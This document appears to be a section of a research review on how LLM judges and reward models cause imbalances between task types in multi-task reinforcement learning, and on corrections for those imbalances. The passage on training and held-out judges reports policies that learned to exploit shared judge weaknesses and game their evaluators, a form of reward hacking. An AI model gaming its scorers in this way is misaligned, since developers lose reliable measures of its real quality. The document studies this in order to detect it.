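Differences in difficulty cause the same problem when LLM judges grade with rubrics. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Focal Reward* that, under fixed weights, responses soon met easy criteria such as fluency but kept missing harder ones. They shifted weight towards the unmet criteria during training without changing the judge or the rubric. The better of their two versions of this method beat the best fixed weighting in all 18 comparisons across three models and six benchmarks. Even a perfectly accurate judge would presumably have the same problem if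 its weights were fixed.

### What a judge could add

Wu and colleagues used no LLM judge, so their results show that gradients can be imbalanced without one, but not that a judge's biases matter little by comparison. The policy gradient multiplies the advantages, which depend on the scores, by ∇ log π, which depends on the text. In the earlier example of a grader that was more reliable on programs than on medical advice, the average push towards good responses was about four times as strong for programs. If programs also had gradients 5.7 times as large for reasons unrelated to scoring, the combined ratio would be about 23. If medical advice had the larger gradients instead, the two effects would nearly cancel, leaving a ratio of about 1.4 in favour of medical advice. This rough calculation shows that a judge's bias could either worsen an imbalance between tasks or hide it.

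Using a judge for some tasks and a verifier for others could also create an imbalance, even if both score accurately. A reward model's scores rarely tie, but in Bay and Yearick's calculation, a verifier would give every response the same score in 44% of the groups. GRPO would then learn from only 56% of the mathematics prompts while giving full weight to nearly every chat prompt.

Cai and colleagues trained this way. A verifier scored the mathematics and a reward model scored the chat, with groups of eight and GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation of each group's scores. They report an imbalance in gradient norms between the two tasks as well as the conflicts. But the tasks differed in their prompts, the kind of text they called for and the way they were scored, so the measurement can't separate the judge's effect from the task's. Entropy is another possible factor, because it usually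 fell during mathematics training and rose during chat training. If the relationship Lv and colleagues found also holds between tasks, chat gradients would tend to grow relative to mathematics gradients, however good the judge.

Later work often cites the imbalance that Wu and colleagues found, as *ASTOR* (2026) does in its background on training one model on several coding tasks, but citing a result doesn't replicate it. The direct test would keep the prompts the same and change only the scorer. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) does this and compares the trained models' performance. It trains on a mixture of mathematics and chat, with a reward model scoring the chat and either a verifier or the same reward model scoring the mathematics. When the reward model scored both, the policy kept the mathematics gains from training with a verifier and added most of the available gains in chat, so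 replacing the verifier with a judge evidently didn't sacrifice the mathematics in that mixture. Measuring each task's gradient norm under both scorers would show how much of the imbalance comes from the judge.

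## Whether mixed-task training produces lopsided models

If fixed preferences cancel and a judge separates good answers from bad equally well in every task type, a model trained on mixed tasks should improve at all of them. But if score spread, taste or unequal gradients matter, the model should improve much more at some tasks than at others, or improve at some at the expense of others. Several mixed-training experiments show what happens in practice, though few isolate the judge's effect.

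Whether a model trained on mixed tasks looks lopsided depends partly on what it is compared with. It can be better at every task than it was before training and still be worse at each one than a specialist, a model trained on that task alone. Losing an ability is a stronger form of lopsidedness than improving less than a specialist, and the evidence that it happens is weaker.

### Changing the prompts and the scorer separately

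Comparisons of verifiers with reward models usually change the prompts as well, pairing the verifier with maths prompts and the reward model with chat prompts. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin and colleagues varied the reward source and the prompts separately. They used PPO without a KL penalty to train Qwen3-4B-Base, which had not yet been post-trained, on 5,000 prompts per run. The reward model, from the Skywork family, had no access to the correct answers.

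| Prompts | Scored by | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half maths, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Half maths, half chat | Verifier for maths, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
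| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

MATH500 and AIME contain competition mathematics problems, and HumanEval contains programming problems. On the chat benchmarks AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, an LLM judge compared the model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model.

Training on chat alone, scored by a judge, raised MATH500 almost as much as training on maths with a verifier (79.2 against 79.8), although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. The chat-trained model fell behind only on the harder AIME problems. Transfer from maths to conversation was much weaker. The maths-trained model scored 29.9 on AlpacaEval, against 61.2 for the chat-trained model, so it missed most of the available improvement in conversation.

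Some of the conversational gain from maths training probably came from learning basic habits, such as ending an answer before the length limit. The model hit the 4,096-token limit on 25.6% of Arena-Hard requests before training and on 1.4% to 3.2% afterwards. Yin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already had those habits. Maths training with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while chat training with the reward model raised it to 35.1. Chat training still helped its mathematics as much as maths training did (MATH500 rose from 43.6 to 47.2 with chat training and to 46.8 with maths training).

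The mixed runs are more relevant to judges. When the reward model scored both the maths and chat halves of the data, the trained model did as well on MATH500 as one trained only on maths prompts with the same reward model, and it scored 19.7 points higher on AlpacaEval. So any offset between the reward model's scores for maths and for chat did no visible harm.

Using a verifier instead of the reward model for the maths half raised MATH500 from 78.6 to 81.0 and lowered AlpacaEval from 54.0 to 46.5. A second run with only the reward model scored 80.6 on MATH500, so most of the maths gain could be chance rather than part of a trade-off between the two tasks. The second run scored 52.5 on AlpacaEval, which suggests the loss there is real. Arena-Hard, however, hardly changed.

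Changing the scorer also altered how strongly the maths and chat halves each affected the model's weights. In the run with a verifier, Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's scale of 0 to 1. If two chat answers originally scored 4 points apart, the division would leave a gap of 0.2, compared with a gap of 1 between a right and a wrong maths answer. PPO's basic advantage preserves such differences in spread, so a different divisor might have changed the balance between maths and chat.

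A simpler explanation for the lower AlpacaEval score is that the mixed run had only half as much chat training as the run on chat alone. When Yin and colleagues trained on a smaller set of 3,000 chat prompts, the model saw about as many chat responses as in the mixed run and scored 46.4, almost the same as the mixed run's 46.5. If so, the verifier did not harm chat performance. Instead, the reward model improved it by scoring the maths answers too, perhaps because it rewarded clear explanations as well as correct results. With one run of each kind, this explanation is only plausible.

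### Mixed training against separate training

Another way to look for interference is to train one model on all the tasks and compare it with specialists trained on one task each. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) does this for mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million examples, then used GRPO to train five specialists for 400 steps each and one mixed model for 1,000 steps. They also merged the specialists, either by combining their weights or by training a single model to imitate all five.

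The mixed model improved on its starting point on all nine benchmarks. It beat the relevant specialist on six and trailed by at most 2.3 points on the other three. It scored close to the best merged model while using 58.3% of the GPU hours. The mathematics, coding and science specialists also tended to improve on each other's tasks.

The mixed model also got worse at checking its own solutions, a loss that did not show up on those benchmarks. When each model judged whether its own solutions were correct, given the full reasoning, the mixed model scored 58.1, down from 83.3 before reinforcement learning, while the specialists scored between 77.0 and 91.1. A model can therefore look balanced on every task it trained on and still get much worse at something that no reward covered. This loss would matter to a developer who wanted to use the model as a judge.

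These results provide little evidence about biased judges, because every task had a checkable reward. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) included one judged task, creative writing, in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking with GRPO on equal amounts of mathematics, code, question answering and creative writing. A large Qwen model judged the writing by comparing each response with a reference and scoring it 1, 0.5 or 0.

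| Task | Before training | Specialist | Mixed model | Share of the specialist's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 43.2 | 66.8 | 64.8 | 91% |
| Code | 29.6 | 52.7 | 48.6 | 82% |
| Question answering | 60.6 | 63.3 | 62.1 | 55% |
| Creative writing | 82.4 | 86.2 | 87.0 | 119% |

The mixed model kept most of the improvement in mathematics and code, and creative writing was the only task on which it beat the specialist. This is weak evidence that the judge's scores pushed the model towards writing, because the lead on writing is 0.7 points, each figure comes from a single training run, and the same judge marked the writing in training and in the final test. Writing also relies on a rather different set of neurons from the other three tasks, so training on those tasks may have interfered with writing less.

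The models trained on a single task were less balanced. Training on code alone raised mathematics from 43.2 to 59.6, whereas training on writing alone lowered mathematics to 39.8 and code to 28.2. This differs from what Yin and colleagues found for chat. Their chat prompts covered many subjects, including a good deal of computing, and their model had more basic habits to learn at the start. Either difference might explain the conflicting results.

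Lin and colleagues found a clearer loss when they trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with ordinary GRPO on equal amounts of mathematics, code, instruction following and chat. The chat score rose from 0.639 to 0.690 and the mathematics score from 0.531 to 0.563, but the code score fell from 0.331 to 0.260. The same mixture improved scores on all four tasks in Qwen3-8B-Base, a smaller base model that started with much lower scores.

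The way GRPO combined updates must have contributed to code falling while chat rose. Lin and colleagues' own training method, which keeps the same rewards but combines updates differently, brought code up to 0.453 and chat to 0.700. The scores alone therefore can't explain the loss in code, even if a reward model scored chat here, as in their smaller experiments. This fits the argument that tasks can interfere without any bias in the judge.

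Cai and colleagues report more persistent interference between mathematics and chat. Their versions of Qwen-2.5-7B trained on both tasks consistently did worse than the best specialist in each, and even a model trained on 90% maths prompts did worse than one trained only on maths. Yin and colleagues used the same Skywork reward model, but their mixed model matched the one trained only on maths. The two studies used different starting models and different algorithms, so it is hard to tell which difference matters.

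Mixed training may also make judges uneven. *RM-OPD* (2026) reports that judges trained with GRPO on a mix of mathematics, code and safety consistently performed worse than judges trained on a single domain. A developer who used such a judge to score all three domains could pass its weaknesses on to a model trained on its scores.

### Uneven gains under a judge

Training on a judge's scores sometimes improves one skill and damages another. In *RLMR* (2025), training on a writing reward model alone raised writing quality from 6.14 to 6.35. It also lowered the score on ComplexBench, which tests how well models follow complicated instructions, from 74.78% to 68.42%, and accuracy on IFEval, which uses simpler instructions, from 83.36% to 80.41%. The losses look large next to the gain, although the scales differ.

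This is good evidence that training on a judge's scores can damage abilities the judge doesn't reward, but the run involved only writing, so bias between task types couldn't have caused the damage. The reward model may have ranked the prose quite well but given too little weight to whether it met the user's requirements. In a mixed run, prompts scored on instruction following might have prevented the loss.

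*Writer-R1* (2026) trained writing models from Qwen3-4B using two ways of building grading rubrics, with the same training procedure and budget. Reinforcement learning raised the overall score by the same amount under both, but this average hid a difference between domains. With rubrics built inductively, the model improved in all six writing domains. With the other rubrics, its score in academic and engineering writing fell from 0.78 to 0.74. The rubrics, and the example responses chosen with them, therefore seem to have affected which domains improved, though a single fall of 0.04 could be chance.

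A reward can also suit some tasks better than others without scoring any of them incorrectly. *Training Emergent Joint Associations* (2025) describes training with a reward for associative thinking, which improved storytelling most and code generation least. One model, Phi-3.5-instruct, got worse at code. Associative answers are probably more useful in stories than in programs, so the same criterion can be a fair measure of quality in one task type but not in another.

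### Why the training judge can hide an imbalance

Developers often follow a run by plotting the judge's average score for each task type. These curves can be misleading even if the judge's habits never change. In the four-part equation for a score, the offset stays fixed and the noise averages out, so over a training run

change in average score = aₜ · (change in quality) + (change in the bonus from taste)

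where aₜ is the score spread. Suppose the true changes in quality are as follows.

| Task type | Score spread | Change in quality | Change in taste bonus | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Essays | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Stories | 0.25 | +1 | 0 | +0.25 |

A training judge can hide a real imbalance between tasks. For example, its scores may show programs and essays improving equally when the essays have only picked up a feature it rewards. It can also show an imbalance that doesn't exist, such as when stories improve as much as programs but their scores rise less. Training makes a hidden imbalance worse over time because it reinforces whatever the judge rewards, including what it rewards by mistake.

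Comparing the training judge with a held-out judge can reveal the difference. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to make a 3-billion-parameter model solve mathematics problems in more varied ways. During training, a Qwen judge sorted the correct solutions to each problem by approach, and rarer approaches received a larger reward. A GPT-5.2 judge that had no part in training then counted the distinct approaches among 16 correct solutions. In an earlier check, the GPT-5.2 judge had agreed with human labels on 85% of pairs.

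| Model | Approaches counted by the training judge | Approaches counted by the held-out judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.031 | 2.302 |
| GRPO without a diversity reward | 1.702 | 1.786 |
| GRPO with a diversity reward | 1.657 | 1.426 |

Training with the diversity reward reduced diversity by 18% according to the training judge and by 38% according to the held-out judge. Training without it reduced diversity by 16% and 22%, respectively. The reward therefore made almost no difference to the training judge's scores, but it made the decline considerably worse by the held-out judge's measure. Lee and colleagues conclude that the policy learned to produce solutions that only the training judge rated as different.

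The experiment covers only mathematics, at one model size, so it does not show an imbalance between task types. But the same thing could happen to a single task type in a mixed run, and it would be hard to detect from the training scores. Measuring accuracy would not have revealed it in this experiment either, since the model with the diversity reward solved slightly more problems on the first attempt than the one without it.

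A held-out judge helps only if it doesn't share the training judge's weaknesses. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as ground truth. They trained smaller judges to imitate those scores, then trained policies against the smaller judges. Some of the smaller judges scored immediately, and others reasoned first.

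Policies trained under judges that did not reason eventually earned nearly the maximum score from those judges, while the scores the large model gave them eventually fell. Larger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it either. Under judges that had learned to imitate the large model's reasoning, both scores rose. Liu, Yu and colleagues read the responses and found that these policies had learned to exploit weaknesses the large model shared with the judges, which a developer could not have seen from the two scores alone.

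Agreement with the large model, the usual check on a judge, would not have predicted these results. A 14-billion-parameter judge that used rubrics but did not reason agreed with the large model slightly better than an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (89.7 against 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet the large model scored the policies trained under these two judges very differently.

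Weaknesses shared by the training judge and the evaluating judge can also make a model look specialised. One policy trained under a reasoning judge scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of a newer version of Arena-Hard and 39.1% on its hard prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The policy's tricks also worked on GPT-4.1, so the gap may reflect where they worked best rather than a particular skill at writing. The two parts also compare the policy with different models. A policy trained under a judge that compared pairs of responses scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, again by exploiting the evaluator.

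Even with an honest policy, the size of an imbalance depends on which judge measures it. Yin and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash rescore some of the responses that a Qwen model had scored. The chat-trained model's lead over the maths-trained one shrank from 31.3 to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval and from 15.2 to 7.7 on Arena-Hard. The order stayed the same, so the direction of the result is fairly secure, but a claim like "chat improved twice as much as maths" would depend heavily on the choice of judge.

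### What a direct test would need

Most of these experiments test the effect of mixing tasks rather than the effect of a scoring bias between them. This includes the comparisons with specialists, even where a reward model scored one of the tasks. Yin and colleagues came closer to testing bias when they changed the scorer for half of the prompts, as did the comparison of rubrics in *Writer-R1*. But a verifier and a reward model differ in the offset and spread of their scores, in what they reward, and in accuracy, so a change in the trained model can't be traced to any one of these differences.

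A direct test would keep the prompts, starting policy and algorithm the same, and add a known bias to the scores of one task type at a time. If the tasks had checkable answers, as in mathematics and code, researchers could distort the verifier's scores for training and use its undistorted scores to measure the result, without a held-out judge. Rad and colleagues did something similar when they added random errors to code test results, but they had only one task type.

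The earlier arguments lead to a different prediction for each distortion. The table applies when the prompt fixes the task type, scores have no upper limit and only the code scores change.

| Change to the code scores | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 to every score | No effect | No effect | Temporary noise while the value function adjusts |
| Triple every score | No effect | Code pushes three times as hard | Code pushes about three times as hard |
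| Add 0.5 for a friendly opening comment | More friendly comments, perhaps in maths too | The same | The same |

If an offset changed the balance between mathematics and code under GRPO, there would be an error in the proof or, more likely, in the training code. The effects of spread and taste are less certain. Code tasks whose gradients are three times as large might improve faster, hold back mathematics or do neither, since the tasks with the largest gradients were not the ones that improved most in Wu and colleagues' experiments. To test the argument about drift, the researchers would also need open-ended requests that the policy could answer in more than one way.

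Experiments should apply each distortion to mathematics in some runs and to code in others, because the tasks may be unequal to begin with. Repeating runs is just as important, because the two identical runs by Yin and colleagues differed by 2.0 points on MATH500. That suggests a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, though two runs give only a rough estimate. With that much noise, each version would need about four runs for a 2-point difference to be twice its standard error.

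This test would not take much compute for a small model. One undistorted version and three distorted versions for each of the two tasks make seven versions, or 28 runs with four repeats. The runs by Yin and colleagues took about three hours each on a machine with eight GPUs, so testing one algorithm at that scale would take about three and a half days.

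## Ways to correct the imbalance and what they cost

Developers can correct an imbalance between task types by changing the scores, the judge or the training algorithm. The right correction depends on whether task types should have the same spread of scores, reward for typical performance, gradient size or final level of skill. Equalising one of these usually leaves the others unequal.

An early correction comes from work on game-playing agents. A player can win a game of Pong by at most 21 points, while scores in some other Atari games reach the thousands, so an agent that learns both at once may neglect Pong. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) describes how tasks with larger or more frequent rewards can distract a learning algorithm. PopArt, a method from 2016, tracks the mean and spread of the total rewards in each game and rescales them so that every game has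 a similar effect on the agent's updates. A single agent trained with it surpassed human-level performance on a set of 57 Atari games. Rescaling doesn't fix errors in a judge's scores, a problem that doesn't arise with games because a game's score is correct by definition and only its scale is arbitrary.

### Dividing by the spread of a task type

*GoLongRL* applies a similar idea to GRPO, using nine types of task about long documents. Each type has its own automatic scorer. For example, an answer to a retrieval question gets 1 or 0, while a summary gets a fraction based on its overlap with a reference. These scorers are not LLM judges, but the spread of their scores varies between task types, as a judge's might.

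GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's scores, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts. Dr. GRPO removes this division, but then the task types with the widest spread of scores can dominate training.

The proposed solution has two steps. The first subtracts the prompt's mean as usual, then divides by one number for the whole task type:

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − prompt mean ) / σ_task, where σ_task = √( average of σ² over the prompts of that type )

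Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores for one prompt. Suppose a batch contains two programming prompts and two essay prompts. The table shows the typical size of their advantages (their standard deviation) under each rule.

| Prompt | Standard deviation of scores | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | Division by task type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.21 |
| Program 2 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
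| Essay 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.39 |
| Essay 2 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.28 |

Dividing by task type makes programs and essays comparable overall. It also keeps the second essay prompt, whose responses all get nearly the same score, from counting as much as the first. Across the nine real task types, the average size of the advantages varied by 54% of its mean under Dr. GRPO, 34% under GRPO and 18% under the new rule.

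The second step gives more weight to rare successes. It estimates the share p of a prompt's responses that count as successes, then multiplies positive advantages by w and divides negative ones by w, where

w = exp(0.5 − p)

If one response in eight succeeds, w is about 1.45, so the success's advantage grows by 45% and the failures' advantages shrink in size by 31%. The advantages for that prompt then add up to more than zero instead of canceling out, as would happen if the baseline were too low. In the toy problems of Chung and colleagues, a low baseline made a policy settle too early on what it had already tried.

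With both steps, a 4-billion-parameter model's average over six long-document benchmarks rose from 62.2 to 63.0. Its score on CorpusQA, which requires combining many documents, rose from 65.1 to 69.6, but its score on a retrieval benchmark fell from 67.5 to 65.5. The method was also sensitive to a setting that decides what counts as a success. At its two extremes, the averages were 61.3 and 61.5, both worse than with ordinary GRPO. No run used the first step alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from equalising the spread.

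Changing the data had a much larger effect. Under ordinary GRPO, expanding the training pool with about 5,200 examples aimed at the model's weak skills raised the average from 55.0 to 62.2, even though each run still trained on 8,000 examples. A developer whose model is weak at one task type might therefore do better to look at that task type's training prompts before rescaling its scores.

### Equal reward for typical performance

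Su, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *MedGRPO*, reshape the scores before GRPO computes the advantages. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about medical videos. In one task it has to mark where a surgical instrument is, and its score is the overlap between its answer and the correct region. Before reinforcement learning, its median score was about 0.5 on one collection of videos and 0.12 on a harder one. They put each score x through a logistic curve:

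reward = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −3 · (x − median) / IQR ) )

The interquartile range (IQR) is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The IQR and median both come from the starting model's scores on that collection and task, so a median response gets 0.5 on every collection and task. The IQR might be 0.20 on the easy videos and 0.08 on the hard ones.

| Score on easy videos | Score on hard videos | Reward |
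|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.99 |

An improvement of 0.04 on the hard videos counts as much as one of 0.10 on the easy videos. The curve thus removes the offset and much of the difference in spread. But it makes the same correction whether the hard collection has low scores because the videos are hard or because the scorer is strict.

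Removing the curve had a dramatic effect.

| Task | Before reinforcement learning | With the curve | Without the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating instruments | 0.177 | 0.202 | 0.010 |
| Finding when an action happens | 0.142 | 0.216 | 0.004 |
| Assessing a safety step in surgery | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.020 |
| Summarising a video (1–5) | 3.596 | 4.184 | 3.805 |
| Describing part of a video (1–5) | 2.757 | 3.442 | 3.469 |

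Without the curve, the model improved at describing videos but lost most of its ability to locate things in them. Su and colleagues attribute this to easy datasets earning higher rewards and so dominating the updates. That can't be the whole explanation, because they used GRPO with its usual normalization, which cancels any constant added to a prompt's scores and any uniform scaling of them.

Another possible explanation is that the model stopped learning to format its answers. In localization tasks, the reward is the accuracy, multiplied by 0.4 if the format is invalid, so when no responses overlap the correct region, they all get a raw reward of zero whatever their format. With the curve, a response with zero overlap on the hard videos would get about 0.011 if its format were valid and 0.004 if it weren't, and GRPO's division would turn that tiny difference into a full-sized push toward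 valid formatting. A formatting failure would explain why free-text descriptions survived, and would help explain the collapse in the safety task, which had no reward of its own during training. A run with raw scores and a separate format reward would test this.

The curve has its own drawbacks. It stays fixed while the policy improves, so scores on a task type the model does well on move to the flat upper part. At a score of 0.80 on the easy videos, the curve is only about 1/23 as steep as at the median. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make up for this when the scores contain little noise, but under Dr. GRPO the task would contribute almost nothing to training. The formula also fails if a judge gives more than three quarters of responses the same mark, because the IQR is then zero.

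### Ranks instead of scores

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR*, keep only the order of the scores. For n responses to a prompt, ranked from 1 for the worst to n for the best, the advantage is

Aᵢ = Φ⁻¹( (rankᵢ − ½) / n )

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentile into the matching point on a standard bell curve. Tied responses share the average of their values. The four poems that scored 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 would get advantages of 1.15, 0.32, −0.73 and −0.73. They would get the same ones if the judge had scored them 9, 3, 2 and 2.

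Replacing scores with ranks removes all differences in how the scores are distributed, including offset and spread. It also limits the effect of outliers. When one response in eight scores higher than the rest, its advantage is 1.53, compared with 2.65 under GRPO. Ranking keeps the judge's order, so any taste or error that puts a worse response ahead of a better one still affects the policy.

Chen and colleagues prove that the method gives every task the same distribution of advantages, but the proof assumes that no scores are tied. With eight responses to a prompt and no ties, the advantages have a standard deviation of 0.92. Right-or-wrong scores produce ties, which lower it to 0.77 if four responses are right and 0.58 if only one is. If a reward model scored chat and a verifier scored mathematics, the chat prompts would therefore have larger advantages. GRPO divides by the standard deviation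 of each prompt's scores, which gives both kinds of prompt a standard deviation of 1, so switching from GRPO to ranks would create an imbalance in this case.

The experiments used verifiers to train an 8-billion-parameter model on reasoning about images. Replacing the ranks with GRPO's usual division lowered accuracy on three benchmarks, from 68.7 to 64.2, 80.6 to 76.2 and 56.6 to 50.5. The method also splits the advantage among the tokens of a response. With ranks but without this split, accuracy was 65.3, 77.6 and 52.8, only slightly better than ordinary GRPO on the first two (65.1 and 76.2) and 4 points better on the third. On two other benchmarks, the full method did worse than the untrained model, scoring 45.6 against 54.1 on one of them. Chen and colleagues report no results without the ranks for those two, so the cause of the losses is unknown.

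### What an equal scale can't fix

Rescaling helps when a judge ranks responses well but uses a narrow range of marks, though not when it often ranks them wrongly. In the earlier example of a grader that was better at judging programs than medical advice, GRPO's rescaling made the advantages equally large for both, yet the average push towards good responses was about four times as strong for programs.

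A developer could close that gap by multiplying the advantages for medical advice by about 4. This would multiply the variance of the updates from medical advice by about 17, because it would amplify the grader's errors along with its correct scores. Under Dr. GRPO, a narrow spread of scores limits how fast a bad grader can harm the policy. Larger advantages would remove that protection, so a grader that scored bad advice above good advice would do damage faster.

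Equalising the spread can also misrepresent people's preferences. In the earlier example of divided annotators, stretching the poems' score gap from 0.4 to the programs' 2.2 would treat a 60–40 split as 90–10. With a KL penalty of strength 1, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of the more popular poem by 9 instead of 1.5. People who like the other kind of poem would get it much less often.

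### Repairing the judge

A judge that rewards the wrong things needs a correction that changes which response scores higher. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, found that reward models overrate the responses of certain language models, including a version of Gemma 2 9B. They corrected this using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The site's Elo ratings imply how often one model should beat another:

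expected win rate = 1 / ( 1 + 10^( (other model's rating − its own rating) / 400 ) )

A 100-point lead implies a 64% win rate. If the reward model gave the overrated model a 90% chance of winning every comparison, subtracting about 1.6 from the overrated model's scores would lower that chance to 64%. Zhu and colleagues find the shift that brings the predicted win rate closest to the human win rate, use the shifted scores to relabel pairs of responses, and fine-tune the reward model on those pairs.

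They also had GPT-5 sort the prompts into six categories and measured the mismatch with human votes in each. The mismatch (0 means perfect agreement) was 0.32 for mathematics and reasoning, 0.54 for creative writing, 0.74 for code and 0.89 for factual questions. This is some of the most direct evidence that a reward model's preferences vary with the task type. But if the expected win rate came from the same overall ratings in every category, some of the variation may reflect real differences in how well the models do each kind of task.

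A single shift for all categories raised the reward model's accuracy from 69.9 to 71.4 on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses that differ in style. A separate shift for each category raised accuracy to 72.3. The gain over the single shift was 1.7 points for chat and 1.3 for mathematics, but only 0.1 for code.

These figures measure the judge, not a policy trained on its scores. During training the policy writes all the responses, so a fixed bonus for one model's answers would cancel out. CHARM can help only if fine-tuning teaches the reward model to give less credit to the style features behind that bonus. Some evidence suggests it does. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on pairs labelled by a reward model corrected with the single shift, and its accuracy on one measure of instruction following rose from 72.1 to 74.5, compared with 72.3 when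 the original reward model labelled the pairs.

The correction can overshoot. Emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in preferred responses as in rejected ones before the correction, but only 0.6 times as often afterwards, so the new labels were biased against emojis. The correction also slightly reduced the accuracy of a reward model that had little initial bias, from 66.3 to 66.0.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, avoid retraining the reward model. They edit only its last step, in which the model multiplies its internal numbers h by a list of weights w and adds up the results to get the score. For a feature such as length or confidence, they find a direction C in which the internal numbers tend to move as the feature increases. They then remove some of the weights' dependence on that direction:

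new w = w − λ · ( w · C / C · C ) · C

If the weights w are (3, 1) and the direction C is (1, 0), setting λ to 1 changes the weights to (0, 1), so movement along C no longer affects the score. Setting λ to 0.5 changes them to (1.5, 1). For each new dataset, the method selects which features to edit based on how strongly the scores vary with each feature and how much editing it would change the scores.

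Averaged over five reward models, the edits raised accuracy by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three benchmarks of misleading style. Compared with using the same edit everywhere, choosing one feature for each dataset was about 5 points better on two of the benchmarks and slightly worse on the third. When Qwen3-4B was trained using GRPO with the edited reward model, its answers averaged 285 words instead of 331, and an independent judge rated their quality 4.53 out of 10 instead of 4.29. For a small Llama model, flattery and needless length decreased while quality stayed the same.

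A developer could treat each task type as its own dataset and edit the judge differently for each. Choosing the edits would take only about 200 unlabelled responses, but without labels, the method can't separate biases from legitimate preferences. If good proofs are usually longer because they include every step, an edit for length might remove credit for completeness. The method also covers only features the developer listed in advance, so it probably wouldn't have caught the goblins. And since each edit removes part of the score, editing task types differently could give their scores different spreads.

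### A separate judge for each task

Another way to deal with a judge that is weak on some task types is to use different judges for different tasks, as Meta did in 2024 with its training method CGPO. *OMNI-THINKER* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a verifier for mathematics and code, text matching for factual questions and, for creative writing, an LLM judge that compares pairs of responses. Its training objective also allows a different KL penalty for each task, which could correct for differences in score spread without changing any scores.

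Using a separate judge for each task type can improve accuracy and remove preferences that don't suit the task, which rescaling can't do. But each judge has its own scale, so the change may introduce new differences in offset and spread. GRPO removes most of these differences when a single judge scores all the responses to a prompt.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can't remove differences in spread between judges that score the same response, because it happens after their scores are added. *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a medical model with separate scorers for qualities such as correctness, usefulness and formatting. If the usefulness scores had a standard deviation of 1 and the correctness scores only 0.1, their sum would mostly follow usefulness. Xu and colleagues therefore put each kind of score on a common scale before adding them. They also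 adjust the weights during training, giving more to weak areas and safety risks and less to scores that repeat the same information.

### Training on one task at a time

Li and colleagues also trained on one task at a time, moving on when each task's data ran out, instead of mixing the tasks in every batch. To choose the order, they trained a separate copy of the model on each task and measured how its accuracy on the others changed. The task whose accuracy fell least after training on the others went first. For Qwen2.5-7B, the order was code, mathematics, factual questions and creative writing.

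| Task | Before training | Trained on that task alone | All tasks mixed | One after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 55.5 | 56.9 | 54.8 | 60.4 |
| Factual questions | 41.5 | 51.3 | 48.8 | 52.2 |
| Code | 29.6 | 36.1 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Creative writing | 74.2 | 78.3 | 83.0 | 84.2 |

Training in sequence did better than mixing on every task, although the difference for writing is within the noise. Both runs used the same scorers, so the improvement can't have come from less biased scores. Also, when two tasks never share a batch, large gradients from one can't overwhelm the other's.

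The order of training matters a great deal. With less favourable orders, accuracy on factual questions fell as low as 36.3, below the untrained model's 41.5. Li and colleagues think this is partly because training on creative writing makes the model's word choices more random in every task, while training on mathematics and code makes them less random. To test this, they trained the original model on factual questions alone and made its sampled responses more random. Accuracy dropped from 51.4 to 13.9, so added randomness can greatly reduce accuracy, though the artificial increase may have been larger than the one caused by creative writing.

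Scheduling the tasks doesn't change the offset or spread of the scores, or the judge's preferences that they reflect. In this order, the task with an LLM judge comes last, so no later training can correct the preferences the model learns from that judge. Choosing the order also requires measurements that take one extra training run per task.

### Changing the gradients

Wu and colleagues found large imbalances even after GRPO's division, so they call for correcting the gradients themselves. The most direct correction would be to compute each task's gradient separately and divide it by its length. The gradients for arithmetic and harder mathematics would then both have length 1, even if the arithmetic gradient had been 5.7 times as long.

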